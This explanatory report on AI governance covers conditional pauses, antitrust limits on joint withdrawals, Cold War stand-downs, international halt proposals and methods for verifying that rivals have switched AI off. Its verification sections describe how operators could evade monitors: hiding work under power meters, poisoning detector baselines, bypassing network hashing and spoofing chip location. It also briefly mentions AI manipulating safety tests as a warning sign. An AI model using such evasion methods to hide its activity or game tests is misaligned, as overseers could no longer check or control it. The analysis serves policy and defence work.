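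The condition about China also fits a pause in development better than a withdrawal. For a deployed model, the list of rivals should depend on who the customers are. Chinese providers handled much of the traffic on OpenRouter in June, so a promise covering software developers who use that service would need to include them. If the model serves US government agencies, the promise could probably leave Chinese providers out.

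### The debate over stopping alone

Writers on AI safety also debated conditional promises in November 2026. The debate began when Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he defines it, safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if others will carry on, and employees who share their concerns should resign. He objects that this position offers no plan if the race continues.

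Alexander's first choice is a global pause on AI development, which he hopes would last decades. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allows, so a two-month lead would give them about two months. They would spend that time studying how to make very advanced AI safe, then release their systems just before the others caught up. A company that had stopped years earlier would have lost its lead by then.

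Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes the same side. Companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, he argues, and if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the essay, though Decker says this did not affect his views.)

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He agreed that a global pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for its failure. But he expected, though he wasn't certain, that reasonable versions of stopping alone would on balance help even with Alexander's second choice.

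Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves staff to safety research and existing products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, recommends that the United States do something similar by pausing AI research first, negotiating with China, and resuming only if the talks fail.

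The assurance game described earlier shows why a limited pause can be a reasonable gamble. If each payoff covers one month, an operator that stops while its rival runs loses 14 instead of 12, so a one-month trial adds 2 to its losses. If the rival then follows and both stay stopped for ten months, the operator saves 12 a month, or 120 in total, so the trial is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 2% likely to follow. The operator needed to be 50% sure of its rival when both made a single choice at the same time, but here it can reverse its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the trial adds 6 to the operator's losses and could save 40, so the rival would have to be more than 15% likely to follow, and it would still have a reason to restart later.

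Irving also disputes that a conditional promise must be easier to obtain than a pause. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do will have to act on ambiguous evidence about what they have done and how they would respond. He argues that companies rarely act on such evidence. By contrast, staff can easily understand and carry out an order to stop a training run for two months. This objection is fair when applied to Anthropic's June statement, which left the evidence undefined, but weaker when applied to a promise that names the evaluators and specifies which finding counts.

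Later in November, Ethereum cryptocurrency network co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's second choice amounts in practice to speeding up. He wrote that the companies that consider themselves careful would race ahead to gain a lead they hope to use later. He proposed instead that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

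Alexander answered that he had always preferred a mutual pause that included governments, followed by a pause among willing companies. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him accepting that those companies might fail to agree on one. Much therefore depends on whether companies would give up a lead they had worked for years to gain, a decision none has yet had to make.

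### Applying the arguments to deployed models

Both sides in November were arguing mainly about the development of new models. Alexander's argument about preserving a lead applies only weakly to withdrawing an existing model. A company that withdraws a model from customers can continue training and still use the model for safety research. It may eventually fall behind because it has less revenue to spend on computing, but a short withdrawal should have little effect on its research lead.

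Irving's proposal depends on keeping the company's losses from the pause small, which is harder with a deployed model because some customers may leave for good. In the example above, if the trial month also cost the company 20 in business from customers who never returned, the required chance that the rival follows would rise from 2% to 18%.

A company that resumes training may have months to find a fault before release, but one that restores a dangerous model exposes people to it the same day. If each running system adds its own harm, a rival's refusal to stop doesn't make the company's model safer. The rule for resuming is easier to defend if the rival's system would do the same damage anyway.

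A conditional promise may in one respect be easier to keep for a deployed model than for a training run. Anyone can check whether a rival's public service still responds, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a training run has stopped. This removes some of the ambiguity that Irving worries about, though it doesn't show whether the rival still uses the model internally.

The moral arguments apply here with little change. Mowshowitz's demand for a very good reason applies to running a dangerous system as well as building one, although most faults in today's products threaten far less than human extinction. Buterin's standard counts against any company that keeps its model on sale because it considers itself more careful than its rivals.

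### Whether US law lets competitors agree to stop

The promise drafted above could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in that group.

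Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in development as a limit on output. The argument is at least as strong for a joint withdrawal, because customers would immediately lose products they were already buying. A company that stops independently does not have this problem, because a violation requires an agreement.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange to stop. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

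| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High |

A formal promise is more reliable if it includes a duty to notify rivals, a way to check compliance, and consequences for cheating. But those features would also help a prosecutor prove the companies had an agreement. Felstead sees a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, because a rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help.

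A company could publish a conditional promise without signing anything, but that may not be safe either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that merely invites a competitor to collude. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a maker of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had signaled on a call with investors the terms on which the company would stop a price war. A promise to withdraw a dangerous product has a different purpose, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about announcing what rivals must do in return.

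Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored agreement aimed at preventing a catastrophe, but companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

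Two steps would reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Neither step would prevent private lawsuits.

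Congress could offer stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research more leniently, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary restrictions that are tied to specific dangers and open to review. He also suggests an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. Such an exemption would help a company warn its rivals about a shared fault, but would not by itself let them agree to withdraw their models.

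The clearest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold, since companies would then not need an agreement with one another. Felstead, writing in June 2026 about pauses in development, thought such a law the least likely option in the near term. Without one, the safest option for a company is to publish its own trigger for withdrawing a model without involving its rivals, but then it has no assurance that they will stop too.

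## Arranging reciprocal stand-downs between states

No company can promise that a foreign army or competitor will stop, so governments have to arrange any shutdown that crosses borders. They can negotiate an agreement under which everyone stops at once. This removes most of the competitive penalty, but the talks may take years, during which every system stays in use. Alternatively, one state can take a limited, visible step alone and invite its rival to match it. That can begin the same day, but the first state bears a penalty until the other follows.

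A visible first step by one state should be enough to get the other to follow in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. A series of steps can still work in a prisoner's dilemma if each state takes a new step only after the other has matched its last one.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the second method in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules, which work as a procedure:

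1. Choose a first step that carries little risk if the rival ignores it.
2. Give the rival no way to predict what the step will be, or when it will come.
3. Announce it publicly before carrying it out, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
4. Keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
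5. Take larger risks as the rival reciprocates.
6. Vary the steps, so that they include trade, science and law as well as weapons.

Osgood added that the state must be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it were not. The Belfer Center stresses that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country's security intact.

Two states can limit the loss from cheating by taking turns standing down their AI systems, one at a time. Suppose each has ten AI targeting systems, and a state that stood down all ten alone would suffer a loss of 100 (an invented figure). If they take turns, a state that is cheated loses only about 10 before it notices and stops. This assumes every system matters equally. If a single hidden system could decide a war, the first nine steps would remove little of the danger, and the last would carry almost all of the risk.

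### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). It gave up little by making the offer, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The offer still put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive.

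That summer, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a complete ban. President Eisenhower then offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States and Britain rushed through some last small tests and stopped on that date. Time reported that they would keep to the halt only if their monitoring system detected no Soviet explosions. The Soviet Union set off two in the first days of November. Eisenhower continued the halt anyway, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing.

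The three countries went almost three years without a full-scale test, although no treaty required it. In 1959, Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Time magazine explained that the halt was holding up work on compact weapons with less fallout. Two days before the extension ran out, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any test in advance. Weapons research would continue in the laboratories.

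The treaty talks stalled over inspection. The United States wanted inspectors, while the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies and wanted to agree on the treaty first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks collapsed and did not recover during Eisenhower's presidency. By early 1961, the American military was urging President Kennedy to resume testing. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records the military's view that the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering national security, though Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings about ending it.

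The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over his proposed German peace treaty, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. Kennedy ordered underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests from April 1962. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year.

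The moratorium resembled a pause in AI development because it stopped an activity needed to build new weapons but left all existing ones in service. It shows that rivals can hold back for years without a treaty if each can detect the other's violations from a distance. But because both sides kept the means to restart, an unrelated dispute was enough to end it.

Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within days, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and the two sides agreed to install a hotline. In July, negotiators finished a treaty in only ten days that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because banning those would have required inspectors. Kennedy won the military's support by promising an aggressive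 programme of underground testing, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons.

These events fit Osgood's scheme well, but it is unclear whether Kennedy had it in mind. The Belfer Center says he knew the book. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the June speech, and that he had not heard of GRIT himself until many years later. The exchange of gestures had slowed by the autumn. West Germany was objecting, an election was approaching, and the Soviet Union had begun making offers that Washington would have had to match.

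### The stand-downs of autumn 1991

The closest historical parallel to switching off deployed systems came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and take some long-range forces off alert, whatever the Soviet Union did. The next day, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave the orders and challenged Soviet leaders to "match their words with their deeds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days after Bush's speech.

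| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 27 September 1991 | 5 October 1991 |
| Bombers taken off alert | 280 | All long-range bombers |
| Land-based missiles taken off alert | 450 | 503 |

Gorbachev also promised to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the combined result "real disarmament at lightning speed". It adds that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so the Americans had good reason to expect him to agree.

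The two countries also gave up little by taking these steps. In July, they had signed a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals by about a third, and the missiles they took off alert were ones they had already agreed to eliminate. Thousands of other warheads stayed ready to launch, so the United States would have lost very little if the Soviet Union had not replied.

Neither side gave the other a right to inspect its cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* reported that, because both had acted unilaterally, each was unsure how far and how fast the other's cuts would go. At the end of October the two presidents set up two working groups, one of which was to keep each side informed of the other's progress. American officials warned against making too much of these groups. Exchanging information would help an honest partner explain a delay, but it could not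 expose cheating.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Bush and Gorbachev could order the stand-downs because the weapons belonged to their own armed forces. A president could do the same with Maven, but private companies run most AI systems. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June shows that a government can force a company to withdraw a model within hours, but not that it could do this to all its companies at once or keep the models offline for months.

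In 1991 the American and Soviet governments also both feared losing track of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, about 27,000 of them, as the country broke up. American and Chinese leaders may likewise both fear losing control of an AI system, but each also hopes to gain from having the better one, a hope that had largely faded from the nuclear competition by 1991.

A switched-off AI system is harder to see than a parked bomber and much quicker to restart. Ground crews need hours to put a bomber back on alert once its weapons have been unloaded, whereas a computer can load a stored model in minutes. Being able to restart quickly makes it safer for a state to switch off first, but it also makes the move less reassuring to its rival. The state could make the move more convincing by making it slower to undo, for example by moving the chips to another site. The rival would still need a way to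 check that no other copy was running.

Third parties are also a greater problem for an AI stand-down than they were for the nuclear test moratorium, which survived four French tests. A stand-down might have to survive continued AI use by dozens of companies and an unknown number of people running open-weight models.

The small sacrifices of the 1991 steps are easier to reproduce. An army could begin by switching off AI systems it already plans to replace, or by stopping one use of AI in one region. For instance, the United States could announce that a single command would select targets without AI for 90 days, and invite China to do the same in a place it chooses. Such a step would remove little danger by itself, but it would give both sides practice in working without AI and in showing that they were doing so. It would be far safer in peacetime than during a war.

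### Proposals for an international halt

Most current proposals instead call for an agreement under which states stop together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research recommends that countries build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects anywhere. Countries could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. A disaster might then persuade them to stop briefly, and later for much longer.

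MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 computing operations, and inspectors would monitor training above 10^22. Countries would gather their AI chips into declared data centres, and each unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

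An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in roughly 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper limit. To get there much faster, a cheat would need many hidden sites or a much larger one.

The draft targets training and research, and MIRI says it would preserve access to current, beneficial AI applications. That would leave some very capable models in use. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the proposed limit. If such a model turned out to have a dangerous fault, its maker could not train a replacement of the same size from scratch. But inspectors who knew what every large data centre was doing could also confirm that a deployed model was off, so the treaty would make a joint withdrawal easier to arrange.

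The most obvious objection is that rival powers will not accept such intrusive controls. MIRI concedes that political obstacles exist today, but replies that governments do not tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from other technologies, that support will grow as more people understand the danger, and that countries could adopt the controls in stages. It also warns that the task will get harder as chips spread. Those are reasons to build the off switch early, but political support may not arrive before the chips have spread too far.

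Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a narrower pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argues that the two countries need to agree only on which warning signs should make both of them slow down, not on values or how fast to develop AI. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If they showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified steps in development. The pact as described covers development and would not withdraw any model from use.

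Wagman raises the main difficulty herself, which is that neither government could be certain the other had stopped. Her answer is that perfect verification is unnecessary if cheating is likely enough to be noticed and expensive enough when it is. Let q be the chance of detection, P the penalty for a country that is caught, and G its gain if it is not. Cheating does not pay if:

q × P > (1 − q) × G

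The penalty has to exceed the gain if detection is 50% likely, and four times the gain if detection is 20% likely. This is a reasonable standard when the advantage is modest, but no penalty would be large enough to deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it impossible to punish. The trigger also needs more precise wording, because two governments could read the same test results and disagree about whether safeguards were keeping up.

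*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of promises. It predicts that if any state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, they will sabotage its project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. Each state would then hold back because it expected its project to fail. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

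The threat targets projects to build much stronger AI, so states could keep using the systems they have. But a data centre that trains new models may also run existing ones for customers, and an attack on it could cut off service to hospitals and banks without warning.

MIRI objects that a state would have to detect a rival's project and disable it before it became dangerous, and that both the threats and the attacks could lead to war. Deterrence might also fail to stop companies from building dangerous systems for ordinary commercial reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to limit the danger of war by having states make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection. MIRI agrees that monitoring agreements could help. With enough such agreements, however, the scheme begins to look like a treaty with unusually violent enforcement.

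| Proposal | What would stop | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's off switch | Dangerous systems and projects, if countries decide to use it | Could be shut down |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Current applications stay available |
| Wagman's pact | Specified development steps, after agreed warning signs | Stay in use |
| Threat of sabotage | Projects aimed at superintelligence | Stay in use, unless an attack hits them too |

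### Where governments stood in late 2026

None of the main government initiatives of late 2026 stated a duty to switch anything off. No other state is a party to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The directors must ensure that the company fixes any problem found, but the company could do that by adding a new filter and keep selling the model.

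The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police, although the accord leaves room for later laws. An outside auditor could still help a future agreement between states, since a foreign government might trust an auditor's report more than a company's own.

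On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Under the first, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". That could include shutting a system down, but the proposal does not specify who would order a shutdown, on what evidence, or whether other countries would have to follow. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, which could settle these questions.

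*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, which are both in the G20. The two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Bessent expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". This gives other governments reason to suspect that joint restraint would preserve the American lead.

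China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on developers to keep AI under human control, and President Xi accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in Lima a year later. Neither text requires anyone to switch off a system. China has also preferred to build its own institutions, and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) concluded from the summits of summer 2026 that China still aims to create an alternative structure for governing AI. Its commerce ministry's attack on Amodei's September essay suggests that Beijing will also judge any offer of joint restraint by the chip controls that come with it.

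## Verifying that a rival has switched off or slowed its AI

An operator that stops only if its rival also stops needs a way to tell whether the rival has done so. How hard this is depends on whether the rival claims to have switched off a named model, kept its total inference below an agreed limit, or stopped using AI for certain purposes.

If a rival says it has switched off a particular model, customers can test the public service, but staff may still be using the model and copies may be running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors must know about every running copy before they can verify how a model is used. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centres, with security tight enough to stop even the developer from moving them. This is impossible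 for open-weight models because their weights are already public.

To check a limit on total inference, inspectors must account for all the rival's chips, whichever models they run, and estimate how much work each has done. Checking that certain uses have stopped is even harder. An army could use the same model on the same chips to plan deliveries and to choose targets, and inspectors could tell the difference only from the requests and answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same problem for civilian work: if a permitted model is capable of restricted research, inspectors must make sure nobody is using it for that.

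### Why inference is harder to rule out than training

The thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data. Inference needs far fewer chips, and each copy of a model can work alone. If one copy needs eight chips (an invented figure), 1,000 chips can run 125 copies, in one building or spread across 125 rooms. A banned model answering questions also looks like a permitted one, because both use the same chips in much the same way.

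Early research focused on training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold in memory. Developers would keep records to prove which training run had produced those weights, and governments would monitor chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. A snapshot might also reveal a banned model on a chip, but training records don't show whether a model is still in use.

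*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, with a precedent and an example of evasion for each. It leaves the detection of banned inference to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers inference, but mainly when it uses thousands of chips for several months. The paper acknowledges that an advanced model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale.

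### Test requests to public services

A test request shows whether a service is answering and, with more effort, which model it runs. A company could keep selling a banned model under a new name, so testers would compare the new answers with the old model's. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that such comparisons show only that two sets of answers are similar overall. A stricter test uses the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. A tester with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can check the answer word by word, which can reveal even a compressed version of the model within 300 tokens.

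Cryptography is another approach. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds and let a customer detect a substituted model if it behaves very differently from the promised one.

These methods can confirm which model answered a particular request, but not that a banned model has stopped answering other people. Baker and colleagues note that public tests would miss private uses such as cyberattacks, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses. Still, simple test requests are available now and cost almost nothing, so they are a sensible first check on a commercial rival.

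### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can find large data centres without the rival's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how much harder smaller sites are to detect, measuring size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Visibility from above |
|---|---|---|---|
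| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually detectable |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW figure is based on one open-source project, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But an operator can also hide a site by building underground or pumping waste heat into a lake, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

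Thermal images may help confirm that a whole data centre is off, because its cooling equipment would stop giving off heat. If the operator only replaces a banned model with a permitted one, the building stays just as warm.

### Electricity use

Utility records can also point to hidden sites, since data centres draw a large and steady load day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips. Wasil and colleagues add that an operator could hide a data centre's consumption by putting the centre inside a power station.

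At a known site, a meter can help to estimate how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. The energy needed for each operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work, up to:

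hidden work = [(r_high − r_low) × W + E] / r_hidden

Here W is the declared work, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a unit of that work could plausibly need, E is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and r_hidden is the least energy a unit of hidden work needs. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

A power meter is much better at confirming that a site is off than that it is running below a limit. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could need between 1 and 1.4 joules each, and overheads are uncertain by 10 joules. That leaves 50 joules of uncertainty, so if hidden work needs 0.8 joules a unit, the operator could hide 62.5 units. If it declares no work, it can hide only 12.5 units, and if it also cuts the power to the cooling and everything else, it can hide almost nothing.

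In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden work was 116% of the machine's full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster, less precise format. One schedule designed to deceive hid at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions, which include re-running the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

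Power meters are more promising for checking a pause in training. In a large training run, all the chips alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated power readings and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random, so this method cannot show whether a banned model is in use.

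Measuring the current supplied to a chip can show whether it is being used to train AI. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current going into one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work 97% of the time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that learned only from declared work, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

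In principle, Kimpson's method could also flag a banned model's inference, because it needs no examples of prohibited work. However, the trial hid only training runs, and all its AI work used models of one small size. An operator could corrupt the recordings that the detector learns from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one of the hidden training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

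### Chip registers and location checks

A register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. Governments could start one with serial numbers and site visits. New chips would be easier to track because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

Chips already sold are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. A million chips could run 125,000 copies of a model if each copy needs eight chips.

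A chip could also prove its location by replying to servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that the reply can be trusted only if the secret key that signs it is secure. An operator that extracted the key could reply from one place while the chip worked in another. Existing chips may not be secure enough to prevent this, and even a genuine reply would not show what the chip is computing.

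### Network monitoring

A model is of little use to people outside a data centre unless its answers can leave the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and show that its declared work had generated it.

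If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is. But an operator might use a cable or radio link that bypasses the device, or hide messages in the timing or wording of ordinary traffic. The device is designed to remove hidden signals from timing and technical headers, but it leaves customers' requests untouched. The device would also miss a banned model whose answers never left the building. Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues expected a small team could develop a demonstration version in a few months.

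MIRI's draft treaty would also let inspectors limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. These chips could still send text to users but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. The limit would help enforce a pause, but it is designed to leave inference running.

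### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, examine logs and see whether machines have power. Suppose a rival declares 100 data centres, 5 of them secretly run a banned model, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that all five escape is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. The table shows how the chance of catching the rival depends on the conditions.

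| Change to the example | Chance of catching at least one site |
|---|---|
| No change | 68% |
| Only 1 site is cheating | 20% |
| Inspectors visit 45 sites | 95% |
| Inspectors draw a new sample of 20 three times | 97% |
| A visit to a cheating site detects it only half the time | 41% |
| All 5 cheating sites are undeclared | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for inference. Inspectors can easily miss a banned model during a visit because an operator can remove it from a chip's memory within minutes. They therefore have to arrive without warning, stay permanently, or find logs the operator could not alter. Inspectors sample only declared sites, so finding undeclared ones requires other intelligence.

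A clean result should therefore reassure the inspecting state less than the 68% suggests. If the state initially sees a 30% chance that the rival is cheating, and any cheating would be at the five declared sites, 20 clean visits reduce that chance to 12%. If any cheating is equally likely to be at undeclared sites instead, the same visits reduce it only to 22%. Whether that is low enough depends on the payoffs, as in the assurance games described earlier.

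Inspection needs no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START nuclear treaty, which let the United States and Russia each carry out 18 inspections a year, and the chemical weapons treaty, which allows inspections at short notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps.

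If inspectors cannot determine what the chips are doing, MIRI's draft treaty requires the operator to power them off, with continual checks that they stay off. This is the most reliable way to verify a shutdown at a known site, because inspectors need only confirm that the chips have no electricity. But it also stops all the permitted work on those chips.

### Chips that report their own work

Chips could keep signed records of which model they ran and on what data. Baker and colleagues explain that this would rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. The records could give inspectors a more complete view than any outside sensor, and could in principle show that a particular model had not run on a chip since a certain date.

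A chip's security features are vulnerable because the operator has the chip and can attack it for as long as it likes. Such features on ordinary processors have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technology. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

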